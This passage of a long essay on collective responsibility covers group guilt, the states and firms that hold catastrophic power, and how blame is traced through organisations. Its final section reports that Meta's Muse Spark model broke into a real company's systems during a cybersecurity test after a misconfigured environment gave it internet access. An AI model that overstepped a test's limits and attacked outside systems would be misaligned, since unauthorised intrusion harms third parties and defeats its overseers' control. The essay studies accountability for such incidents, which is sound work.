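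Oddly, this means that people who try to help and bungle it can be guilty as a group, while people who ignore the victim cannot. Petersson can accept this because those who ignore the victim are individually guilty, probably of something worse. But group guilt in his sense is then uncommon, and applies to people who had already begun to consider what they could do together.

### Narveson's translation into persons

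The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson denies that even these groups are responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2002 that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility, because only they are moral agents. On his view, statements about what a group did or ought to do must be translated into statements about particular people. H. D. Lewis had defended a harsher version in 1948, when people were debating the guilt of the German people. He called collective responsibility barbarous because it means blaming some people for what others did.

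Narveson's translation works well on the train. The woman who asked for help did nothing wrong, and each of the others refused to join her although joining would probably have spared the victim. That is a serious charge against each of them, and it is hard to see what also charging "the passengers" would add. The translation also works for the pair at the girder, since either of them could have said "fine, on ten". It works less well for a large group whose members are all mildly stubborn, because one person's giving way might have changed nothing. Perhaps the group's failure is then more than the sum of the members' faults, but Narveson's method is still more useful in practice, because it requires an accuser to say who should have done what.

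He also sorts groups by whether people can choose to enter and leave them. Responsibility is greatest when people can choose both, less when they can choose only to leave, less again when they can choose only to enter, and smallest or absent when they can choose neither. Humanity ranks last, since nobody chose to join and people can leave only by dying. Affluent people rank higher because, although many were born affluent, they could give their money away. This ranking suits blame for what a group does better than blame for failing to help. A passenger who can't leave the train between stations isn't thereby excused from helping.

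At the other extreme, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that people share responsibility for wrongs done anywhere simply because they are fellow human beings, and above all for crimes they witness or know about. On this view, all of humanity would share the guilt for a nuclear war. Individualists object that this holds people responsible for what they cannot control, and a subsistence farmer would be guilty along with the head of state who gave the order.

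### From seven people to eight billion

How far Held's charge extends depends on whether people know that action is needed, whether they know that the others know, and whether anyone has a way to start organising. The train passengers meet all three conditions, because they can see the attack, they can see one another seeing it, and any of them can speak. Stanley Bates argued against Held in 1971 that her strangers are less random than she suggests, because they share a problem and can talk to each other. His point supports her verdict about the train, but it is also a reason to be cautious about extending that verdict to people who can't talk to each other.

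Now suppose the attack takes place at night in the courtyard of a block of flats. A neighbour at her window may hear the screams but can't tell whether anyone else has heard them or has already called the police. So knowledge that others know fails first, and the walls are enough to prevent it even among a few dozen people. The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which influenced Held and other philosophers, became famous as a case of this kind, although early newspaper reports greatly exaggerated how many neighbours had watched. Each neighbour who heard her still had a duty to call the police, even though anyone who slept through the attack is excused.

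Petersson considers a country that fails to overthrow a brutal regime. Some of its people may be shepherds in remote areas who know nothing about politics, and he thinks it would be absurd to blame them for not organising. The others may all know the regime is brutal and guess that most of their neighbours agree, but the regime prevents them from communicating. So the population could have overthrown it by acting together, but nobody could start. In a more realistic case, some people could have persuaded others to join a revolt. Petersson would blame those people individually, and perhaps some subgroups collectively, but not the population as a whole.

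Knowledge of the need is very uneven among the world's eight billion people. About a quarter are children under fifteen, and many adults have had little chance to learn what a nuclear war or several degrees of warming would do. Even if we exclude all of them, as we excluded the sleeping neighbour, billions of people do know. Most of these also know from newspapers and television that many others know, which the walls prevented the neighbours in the block of flats from learning.

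But they don't know whether the others will do their part, and Schwenkenbecher thinks joint action requires this knowledge. She imagines five million citizens of rich countries who each use less energy. Their savings merely add up if each acts privately, without expecting anyone else to do the same, but they act jointly if they belong to a campaign and each counts on the rest. The campaign had somebody to start it and a way to join, and humanity has nothing comparable. A passenger who says "let's stop this" reaches everyone who is needed, but no appeal reaches eight billion people and tells each of them what to do. People also disagree about what should be done, since some think nuclear disarmament would make war less likely and others think the opposite. Humanity therefore can't be blamed for failing to take an obvious step, and it could be blamed for failing to organise only if it had a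 way to begin.

Humanity as a whole therefore escapes responsibility because it has no way to start organising, even though the first condition to fail as a group grows is that members know that the others know. Schwenkenbecher agrees that all human beings together cannot have a duty to stop climate change, though she stresses that this depends on circumstances, not theory. Joseph Metz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that a group that did nothing about global warming could have acted together and prevented the harm. But it could have done so in the same sense that Petersson's silenced population could have overthrown its rulers, which is not enough for blame.

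The affluent are a stronger candidate for group responsibility than humanity as a whole, but they still don't qualify. Most of them know about the dangers, and many live where they can vote, publish, demonstrate and found organisations. However, they are an income bracket, and a dentist in Osaka can no more call them together than a farmer in Malawi can call together humanity. The dentist can start or join a smaller group, and if she never does, she is individually to blame, but the affluent as a group are not.

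### Scientists who can reach one another

Many groups fall between the passengers on a train and the whole human species, and Held's categories fit them badly. Radenovic (2024) objects that Held divides groups into those with clear decision procedures, such as states and corporations, and random gatherings, which leaves out nations and ethnic groups. Larry May, another defender of shared responsibility, distinguishes groups with enough potential leadership to organise themselves from random collections that lack it. May's test seems more useful because it depends on a group's ability to organise itself rather than on its type.

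The scientists of one field can pass this test. They read the same journals and meet at the same conferences, so when a danger in their work becomes known, each can be fairly sure that the others have heard of it. A few respected members can then call the rest together, as molecular biologists did in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming the work. If the field had known of the risk and nobody had spoken, Held's charge of failing to organise would have been fair. Under Narveson's translation, the charge would have fallen mainly on the leading researchers, because others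 would have listened to them.

A field passes the test only to the extent that its members can talk freely. In the same decade, the Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme. A biologist inside it could not have written to a journal about its dangers or known which colleagues abroad were doing similar work. That biologist was more like Petersson's silenced citizen than Held's passenger. Even an open field is responsible as a group only for what its members could have organised to do, such as warning the public or delaying their own experiments, and not for what a government later does with the results.

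## Naming the states, firms and people who hold the power

If humanity can't decide anything, the power to destroy it must belong to somebody in particular. The writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis argued something similar in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), two years before the first atomic bomb. He asked who had gained power from what people called "Man's conquest of Nature", using the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive as examples. Anyone who pays the fare may fly in peacetime, but paying to be carried doesn't make a man strong. Whoever owns or sells the machines can withhold them from others, and people who never fly may still be bombed from the air. Lewis concluded that man's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

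Lewis thought his point would hold even in a well-run world, where better morals had stopped people from misusing technology. If the public owned the factories and laboratories, one nation would still have power over others, and even under a world state the government would have power over the population. He also applied the point to generations. Each one shapes the world the next inherits, so an age that gained full control over its descendants would leave them weaker, however good the machines it left them.

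Lewis was mainly worried about planners who would remake human nature through eugenics and conditioning, so applying his argument to bombs and coal extends it. The argument fits bombs very well but climate change less well, because nobody warms the planet in order to rule anyone. Still, it is useful to ask, as Lewis did, who can use or withhold any power "we" have gained, and who is subject to it.

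### Kemp's agents of doom

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), has made a modern version of the argument. In *Agents of Doom*, an essay for BBC Future, he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to the same source, which he called "secretive, unchecked, power" in a passage CSER quotes. He repeated the charge in a 2025 Guardian interview, which the Burlington Gazette reprinted as *History is best told as a story of organized crime*. "This is not about all of humanity creating these threats," he said. He blamed a very small number of wealthy, secretive groups, and named the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry.

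Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) places these groups in a long history of societies built on domination, which he calls Goliaths. Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) reports Kemp's view that small elites came to dominate societies over the past 12,000 years by hoarding resources such as land, and that the resulting inequality was a main cause of their collapse. He thinks the next collapse would be global. This may be a good explanation of why societies break down, but it doesn't show who makes warheads or pumps oil today, which has to be counted separately for each technology.

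The three names also need to be replaced with more specific ones before anyone can be held responsible. "The fossil fuel industry" has trade associations and lobbyists but no board that sets production for every company, so it is no more a group agent than "the affluent" are. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, is a group agent, and so is the US Department of Defense.

### Nine nuclear states

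The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and potentially usable, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. Russia had about 4,400 of the stockpiled warheads and the United States about 3,700, together 83 per cent. China had about 620, and the other six states had little more than 1,000 in total. Russia and the United States also had nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles.

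A state's share of the world's warheads is a poor measure of its power to ruin human life. India and Pakistan together have about 360 warheads, less than 4 per cent of the usable total. But some climate scientists have modelled a war between them in which soot from burning cities dims the sun and cuts harvests around the world. If those models are even roughly right, the two governments have far more than 4 per cent of that power. A state with 4,000 warheads may have less of it than its share suggests, because it can't destroy the same cities twice.

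The table of nine also gives Germany a zero, although German pilots are assigned to drop American nuclear bombs in a war. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 of these bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly the United Kingdom. The bombs remain in American custody, so the host countries can't use them alone, but they help store them. Belarus may be in a similar position. The Belarusian and Russian governments both claim that Russian warheads are there, but Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence.

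All these figures are outsiders' estimates, and Kemp's word "secretive" fits the nuclear states well. New START, the treaty that used to provide official data on Russian and American deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Democracies have become more secretive too. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in French warheads and that France would no longer disclose how many it has.

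The people who can order a launch are harder to count. In the United States, the law lets the president order one alone. The French president and the British prime minister have similar authority. India and Pakistan assign the decision to small committees under the prime minister. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for transmitting launch orders, and outsiders disagree about whether the president needs the other two. Very little is public about the procedures of China, North Korea and Israel. The number of people with formal authority is therefore somewhere between nine and a few dozen.

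The formal answer also leaves out people who could launch nuclear weapons without authority, as the officers of the submarine B-59 nearly did. Many nuclear weapons now have electronic locks that prevent this, but British officials have said that their submarine crews don't need a code from London to launch. A leader with sole authority also depends on what other people tell him. Korda warns in the SIPRI release that leaders in authoritarian states may not receive accurate data in a crisis.

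### Thirty-two fossil fuel producers

The best-known count for fossil fuels is Carbon Majors, a database that the geographer Richard Heede started and the British think tank InfluenceMap now runs. Its latest release traces more than half of 2024's fossil carbon dioxide emissions to 32 producers, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. The year before, 36 producers accounted for half, and five years ago 38 did. InfluenceMap traces 70 per cent of emissions since the Industrial Revolution to 178 producers, and a third to 22.

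The five largest emitters in 2024 were all state-controlled: Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom. They accounted for 18 per cent of the total, while the five largest investor-owned companies accounted for 5.5 per cent. The Dutch business site Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Carbon Majors* also reports that 17 of the top 20 belong to governments that opposed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels at the 2025 UN climate summit, COP30, which more than 80 countries had backed.

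The 32 companies were responsible for half of the CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and cement. Gilliver (2026), writing for Euronews, described this as half of "the world's CO2 emissions", but those also include emissions from other sources, such as farmers clearing forest. Kemp (2023) himself warns that climate change can't easily be separated from the other pressures people put on the planet.

According to Carbon Majors, about 88 per cent of the emissions it records come from customers burning what the producers sold. The rest come from the producers' own operations, such as flaring gas. InfluenceMap multiplies the carbon content of each company's fuel by the amount the company extracted, and leaves out oil that the company bought from others and resold. The database therefore shows who took carbon out of the ground, but not who burned it or what any company knew or could have done instead.

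Mergers alone can lower the number of producers, so a drop doesn't necessarily show that anyone set out to concentrate power over emissions. When ExxonMobil bought the shale producer Pioneer in 2024, two companies became one, but the same wells kept pumping.

"Secretive" is also a poor description of these companies' production. Heede could build the database because most producers publish annual reports, and some file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some oil companies did conceal what their own scientists had told them about warming, but that serious charge has to be proved for each company. Not every large producer fits Kemp's picture of a small group that brings out the worst in people. Coal India mines fuel for power stations that supply hundreds of millions of Indians, many of them poor.

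### One cargo of oil, counted three ways

Suppose a tanker carries two million barrels of Saudi crude to China. Burning the fuels made from one barrel releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the whole cargo will release about 860,000 tonnes. Chinese trucks and factories burn all the fuel while making and moving goods, and a quarter of those goods go to buyers in Europe.

- **By producer**, Saudi Aramco is charged with all 860,000 tonnes, because it extracted the oil.
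- **By country**, in the usual territorial sense, China is charged with all 860,000 tonnes, because the burning took place there. Saudi Arabia is charged only with what it emitted in pumping the oil.
- **By consumer**, people in China are charged with 645,000 tonnes and people in Europe with 215,000, because they use the goods. Aramco and the factories are charged with nothing.

All of these answers are correct. Each method assigns the same carbon to someone who could have decided differently. Aramco and the Saudi government decide whether to develop an oilfield. The Chinese government decides which kinds of power stations and trucks to allow. A buyer in Europe decides whether to replace a washing machine that still works.

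The differences are just as large with real figures. Asia Financial's *Half of Global C02 Emissions Come From 32 Companies* puts Aramco's 2024 emissions at 1.7 billion tonnes, mostly from exported oil. Saudi Arabia's territorial emissions are less than half that. Arise News' *32 fossil fuel firms responsible for half of global co2 emissions* reports that Aramco would be the fifth-largest polluter if it were a country, just behind Russia. The comparison conveys the company's size, but it mixes two ways of counting emissions, since other countries' totals already include most of Aramco's.

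Counting emissions by consumer instead of producer gives a much larger group. *Two-thirds of global warming since 1990 caused by world's 'wealthiest 10%'* (Tandon, 2025) describes a study that attributed 65 per cent of the 0.61C of warming between 1990 and 2020 to the emissions of the richest tenth of humanity. That is about 800 million people, including many teachers and nurses in rich countries. This 65 per cent can't be added to the producers' 50 per cent, because the two figures cover different periods and largely the same fuel.

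An inquiry therefore has to settle its question before choosing a method. It should count by producer to find out who could have left oil in the ground, by country to judge governments' energy policies, and by consumer to decide who benefited. Aramco's lawyers will prefer the consumer count and rich consumers will prefer the producer count, so readers have reason to check who chose the method.

### Frontier AI and engineered pathogens

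The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models, are also few. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among those in China. But there is no agreed line between frontier models and the rest. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A developer who finds a training method that needs less computation could build an equally capable model below that threshold. The list is longer if it includes projects that aim to build AI with general, human-like abilities but haven't done so. In a 2020 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum found 72 projects with that aim, most of them small.

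A list of AI developers leaves out companies that could stop them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips they use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print those chips. The list also leaves out everyone who downloads a published model, which its developer can't take back. And while the nuclear states already have their weapons, people disagree about whether the AI systems these companies are building could ever end or ruin human life.

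No comparable count exists for engineered pathogens, which are viruses or bacteria altered to make them more harmful. Analysts can estimate a nuclear arsenal because a warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large, conspicuous plants can produce, but a pathogen can be grown from a sample too small to see. A laboratory making a vaccine also needs much of the same equipment and training as one making a weapon, so a visitor may not be able to tell them apart. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but did not create an inspection body, and the Soviet Union continued its secret programme after signing it.

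Counting the several dozen laboratories with the highest level of biological containment would measure precautions, and somebody reckless could do dangerous work without them. Counting people with the right skills isn't much better, because the skills needed keep changing. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail, for about $100,000. They were experts, and horsepox isn't dangerous to humans, but their project didn't need a facility as easy to find as a uranium enrichment plant. Biologists also disagree about whether any engineered pathogen could threaten humanity as a whole, so it isn't clear what to count.

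### Customers, voters and rivals

Kemp's critics can reply that these groups are powerful only because millions of others sustain them. Aramco would pump very little oil if nobody bought it. According to Inside Climate News, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, told a White House meeting that his product would be in great demand for many decades. Voters also support nuclear weapons. The British Labour Party promised in 1983 to give them up and lost the election badly, though other factors contributed to its defeat.

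The holders of power don't act alone, but buying fuel doesn't give people control over its supply. A nurse who drives to work because her town has no bus can't close an oilfield. She can vote for a government that would build a railway, and Kemp told Nautilus that people achieve far more as citizens than as consumers. But citizens can only judge what they know about. In 1947 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a handful of ministers decided to build an atomic bomb without telling Parliament or even the full cabinet. Voters therefore had no say in whether Britain acquired nuclear weapons, though by 1983 they had a say in whether it kept them.

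Companies and governments also work to keep their customers and voters. InfluenceMap accuses the largest emitters of lobbying against climate policy. The producing states that blocked the plan at COP30 were shaping demand as well as responding to it. Consumers may still bear some responsibility for their share, but the number of consumers doesn't mean that producers bear little.

Rivalry limits the holders of this power in a different way. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes a cycle in which the great powers protect their own security in ways that make everyone less secure. The nuclear states are therefore only partly "unchecked". Nobody at home can easily stop the American president from launching, but he isn't free to disarm without considering Russia and China. These governments still hold the weapons, though rivalry may excuse some of what they do.

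### When the tools become cheaper

The list of those who hold the power is short when a technology needs oilfields, enrichment plants or huge data centres. If a small laboratory could one day do comparable harm, the list would grow, and it would matter much more who might want to cause it. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Phil Torres, a philosopher who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, argued that researchers had studied dangerous tools in detail but neglected the agents who might use them. Torres pointed out that a tool does harm only through an agent, who may act by accident or on purpose ("error or terror").

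Torres sorted the agents into kinds:

- **Religious terrorists**, especially those who believe that they must bring about the end of the world.
- **Ecoterrorists** who think the planet would be better off without people.
- **Idiosyncratic actors** with private motives, such as a school shooter who would kill everyone if he could.
- **Rogue states.**
- **A superintelligence**, meaning a machine far more capable than any human being, whose aims conflict with human survival.

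The classification helps in thinking about deliberate destruction because deterrence works on only some of these agents. A state usually has cities it wants to keep, but someone who hopes to die in the catastrophe can't be threatened with it. So far, though, people who wanted mass death have mostly lacked the means. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

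Sorting agents by motive can also draw attention away from those who already have the means. The United States and Russia have most of the usable warheads, and either could end the world without meaning to. Torres could reasonably place them under "error", but error would then be the more urgent of the two categories at present. Cheaper biotechnology may change this, but it would add to Kemp's list without removing anyone.

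### Who speaks for humanity

Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the people who study existential risk and speak in humanity's name don't represent it. They say the field's most influential approach combines the study of extinction with the moral view that nearly all value lies in a vast, technologically advanced future, a view held mainly by a small and powerful minority. They think this view affects which dangers researchers study and which remedies those researchers will consider. Cremer and Kemp want a more varied field and more democratic decisions about how much risk to accept.

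One reply is that people can oppose human extinction without sharing this outlook. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that a catastrophe would also wrong people alive today and betray the efforts of past generations. That is a good answer for nuclear war, but a weaker one for existential risks other than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches advanced technology. A farmer who was never consulted, and who hopes her grandchildren will live much as she does, might not call that a catastrophe.

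Defenders of the field can also say that the people who issue a warning don't need to represent humanity. The biologists who signed Berg's letter in 1974 didn't, and a more representative group of signers would not have made the letter any truer. This is a fair reply when the dispute is about facts, such as how far a virus might spread. But expertise in viruses gives nobody a special claim to decide how much people alive today should give up to reduce a risk.

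Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst outcome, but they saw a bigger difference between peace and the 80 per cent catastrophe than between that catastrophe and extinction. Many changed their minds when asked to imagine that survivors would go on to a very long and good future. Most people therefore seem to share the field's wish to avoid extinction, but without prompting they don't seem to share its reason for ranking extinction so far above other disasters. Cremer and Kemp's charge therefore applies mainly to experts who set priorities on humanity's behalf, and much less to those who only point out a danger.

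## Tracing a decision through an organisation

A list of states and companies shows which bodies hold the power, but investigators usually also want to know which people inside them are responsible. In August 2007 the US Air Force meant to fly disarmed cruise missiles from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. One crew took a rack of six missiles out of storage without noticing that they still carried nuclear warheads. Another crew towed the rack to the bomber, and the navigator inspected only the rack under the other wing, whose missiles carried dummy warheads. For about 36 hours nobody in the Air Force knew that six nuclear weapons were missing.

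In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does, and in so many ways, that the people responsible for the result are hard to identify. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel later defined the problem differently, as a situation in which a group is responsible but none of its members is.

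### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

Blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy is the simplest solution and always identifies someone, but Thompson objected that senior officials often neither know nor control what happens below them. Subordinates use their discretion, agencies bargain with one another, and routines remain long after the people who introduced them have left. An adviser with no formal authority may have shaped a policy more than the minister who signed it.

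He also thought that leaders take responsibility as a ritual, which may do them very little harm. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy told reporters that he was "the responsible officer of the government" and, in the same answer, declined to discuss what had gone wrong. His approval rating rose to 83 per cent.

Still, blaming the leaders is sometimes fair. In 2008 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the Air Force's civilian head and its top general resign, partly because of the Minot flight. Neither man had been near the missiles, but Gates complained that the Air Force had let its standards for handling nuclear weapons decline for years, and its leaders could have noticed that.

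The opposite answer is to blame everyone who took part. Thompson objects that this treats the official who pushed for a policy, the one who argued against it and the clerk who typed it as if they had done the same thing. Some people instead blame "the system" rather than any individual. Voters then have nobody to question or remove, so the officials who ran the system can keep their jobs.

Thompson himself judges officials one at a time. An official is responsible for an outcome if something he did or failed to do contributed to it, and if he was neither compelled nor unavoidably ignorant. This responsibility belongs to the person rather than the office, so he keeps it after a transfer or resignation. It also covers faults in the organisation, because somebody designed the bad procedure, or noticed it and left it alone. At Minot the navigator would answer for checking only one wing, and any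 commander who knew that crews skipped inspections would answer for tolerating it. Judging individuals takes much more work than demanding a resignation, but it is the only one of these answers that depends on what each person did.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied Thompson's problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Faulty software was a large part of the cause. Nissenbaum found four barriers that stop anyone from having to answer for harms like this:

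- **Many hands.** Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all contributed to the overdoses, and no single mistake explains them.
- **Bugs.** Engineers say, correctly, that every large program contains errors. People then come to treat a particular error as a piece of bad luck, even when ordinary testing would have found it.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** "The computer made a mistake" sounds like an explanation, so people stop asking who built it or who relied on it.
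- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim full property rights in their programs, while their licences deny responsibility for any damage the programs do.

Only the first barrier comes from the way people build complex things. The others are habits and legal arrangements, which people can change. Nissenbaum wanted the profession to adopt explicit standards of care, so that investigators could distinguish unavoidable errors from careless ones. She also wanted software producers to be strictly liable for the damage their software does. But she warned against confusing liability with accountability. A company can compensate a patient's family without anyone explaining why the machine was on sale.

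### French's internal decision structure

Thompson and Nissenbaum both look for responsible individuals. The American philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can itself be responsible, because it has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which post and who must approve what, and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's rather than somebody's private act.

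French imagines three executives deciding whether the oil company Gulf will join a uranium cartel. They read reports from their subordinates and then vote. One might vote yes because of a bribe, and another because he is tired of arguing. But if they follow the procedure, and joining fits the company's established policy, Gulf has joined the cartel for reasons of its own, which none of the voters need share. If an executive signs the same agreement without authority, only he has acted.

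The account helps an investigator decide where to look, but it can excuse companies too easily. A firm with an excellent safety manual that everyone ignores could disown every accident as a breach of policy. An inquiry therefore has to find out which rules people followed in practice and which breaches their managers tolerated. French also leaves it unclear why a company's reasons should be more than a summary of its members' opinions. List and Pettit give a better argument that they are, based on the arithmetic of voting.

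### Three directors and a discursive dilemma

Suppose a company will start a risky project only if the benefit is large and the safeguards will hold. Its three directors agree on this rule but disagree about the facts.

| | Is the benefit large? | Will the safeguards hold? | Start the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

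Each premise passes by two votes to one, but if the directors vote directly on the project, they reject it by the same margin. Although each director has reasoned correctly from their own beliefs, a company that adopted all three majority views would contradict itself. It would believe that the benefit is large, that the safeguards will hold, and that it should start any project that meets both conditions, yet also that it should not start this one. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma.

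The company could vote only on the project, but then it can't give a regulator or a court a consistent set of reasons for the result. Or it could vote on the premises and accept whatever follows from them, but then it starts a project that two of its three directors oppose. List traces the problem to a 1986 article about courts by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, and his own version is more extreme. In it, three judges must decide whether a defendant did something, whether a contract forbade it and whether the contract was valid. Each judge doubts a different one of these premises, so each thinks the defendant is not liable. But every premise passes by two votes to one, so a court that votes on the premises finds him liable even though all three judges think he isn't.

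Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. According to List, no democratic group can always follow its majority on each of several connected questions and still have consistent judgements.

Suppose the company votes by premise, the project starts, the safeguards fail and people are hurt. Adams is the easiest to judge, since he wanted the project and was wrong about the safeguards. Clark was wrong about them too, and without her vote that premise would have failed. She can say she never wanted the project, but that is a poor defence if she was careless about the safeguards. Brown was right about the danger. His vote on the benefit was also necessary for the project to go ahead, but it would be odd to blame him for an honest and perhaps correct opinion.

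After the count, Brown and Clark could both see that the company was about to do something they both thought it shouldn't, and either could have asked for a direct vote. Whoever persuaded the board to vote by premise also bears some responsibility, since the choice of procedure decided the outcome. But if Adams and Clark relied on a careful engineer's report, they may have done nothing wrong. The remaining candidate for responsibility is then the company, perhaps because it let a bare majority of non-engineers settle a question of safety.

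### Whether blame stays with the group

Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, thinks that the company is never to blame in addition to its members. He argues that when people say the US Supreme Court ruled segregation unconstitutional, they mean that each justice, and nobody else, contributed in that role to bringing the ruling about, so the court isn't a tenth agent beside the nine justices. On what he calls the factor model, any claim that a group is to blame must resolve into blame for its members, "with none left over for the group per se".

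His main argument is practical. People blame a group partly to change how it behaves, and a group can behave differently only if its members do. If a verdict against the group implies nothing about what any member ought to have done, nobody has a moral reason to change, and the verdict can't help change the group's behaviour.

Ludwig thinks that acting with others doesn't reduce a person's blame. In his example, a gang of ten men beats someone to death, and each lands an equal number of equally hard blows. He concludes that each man is fully responsible, because if each were to blame for only a tenth of the death, they could have made themselves less guilty by recruiting more friends. This seems right about the gang, but all ten of them wanted the victim dead, while Brown and Clark didn't want the project. For lack of space, Ludwig's chapter leaves out authority, hierarchy and delegated tasks,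 which are what make organisations hard to judge.

List replies to this kind of view by comparing a company to a person. A person's visual cortex and muscles contribute to what she does, but the agent is the person herself. Similarly, he thinks, a company's acts are its own, even though they depend entirely on its members. He accepts that members may still be to blame for carrying out those acts, for authorising them as directors or shareholders, or for designing the organisation badly. But he sees no reason why their blame should always add up to the company's.

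The discursive dilemma supports List less than it first appears to. It shows that a group's judgement can differ from those of its members, but not that the members are blameless when the group acts on that judgement. List concedes that the court case gets more complicated if a judge can be responsible for a verdict without having voted for it. For a board of three people who can hear one another, Ludwig's approach probably accounts for all the blame.

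List's view is more plausible for a large organisation in which nobody votes on both premises. In a defence ministry, one committee might certify that a new missile is needed and another that it is safe, and the money might then be released automatically under a standing rule. Each committee could do careful work without any official ever considering whether to build the missile. Ludwig would have to look for whoever wrote the rule, who may have died decades ago.

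### Punishing the firm or its people

List, following Pettit, uses the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found that the company was sloppy "from top to bottom". But a manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990 because English law could convict a company only if one of its senior people was personally guilty, and the prosecutors couldn't prove that any of them was.

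Ludwig could answer that the inquiry found plenty of individual fault. The man whose job was to close the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have made sure they were closed had gone to the bridge. Managers had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light that would show whether the doors were shut. Part of the shortfall therefore came from the law of manslaughter, which could not be applied to faults of this size, so the shortfall is weak evidence that the members' moral blame was too small.

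If List is right, courts should also punish the company itself. He suggests fines, limits on what it may do, and temporary bans. He would also require powerful organisations in dangerous fields to show, before they get a licence, that they have procedures for judging right and wrong and acting on those judgements. By that standard, the ferry company should not have been allowed to run ferries if it had no such procedures. Britain moved some way towards punishing organisations themselves in 2007, with a law that lets a jury convict an organisation of manslaughter because of how its senior managers ran it, without first convicting any of them.

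Fines fall on shareholders and employees who may have done nothing wrong. They are also hard to impose on the organisations that matter most here. Nobody licenses nuclear-armed states, and their taxpayers would pay any fine.

If Ludwig is right, reform means finding the people who could have acted better and changing what people in their posts must do. This works well when a few people ran a bad procedure, but the organisation may dismiss them and keep the procedure. Ludwig could reply that whoever keeps it is then to blame, which is true but may not help the next victims much.

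The two approaches are compatible for most of an investigation, since List also wants to judge the members. They differ when an inquiry has dealt fairly with every individual and the penalties still seem too light for the harm. Ludwig would stop there, while List would ask whether the organisation was also at fault.

### Meta, Irregular and a test that went wrong

A recent case from the AI industry did far less harm than the ferry disaster, but its chain of decisions is short enough to follow. On 5 August 2026 Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an Israeli company that tests AI models for their developers.

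- **Meta** chose the tester, supplied the model and could have insisted on checking the set-up. Its spokesperson told Gold that Irregular's error had inadvertently given the model access to the internet. Meta said that it had learned of the breach from Irregular, was still investigating and would publish "a full retrospective" once it had the facts.
- **Irregular** designed the test and controlled the network on which it ran. It at first called the matter the same issue that another client, Anthropic, had disclosed a week earlier. A later blog post, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, gave more detail. The staff had invented a name for the target company and, through "human oversight", had missed that it matched a real web domain. Some models then took the real site for part of the exercise.
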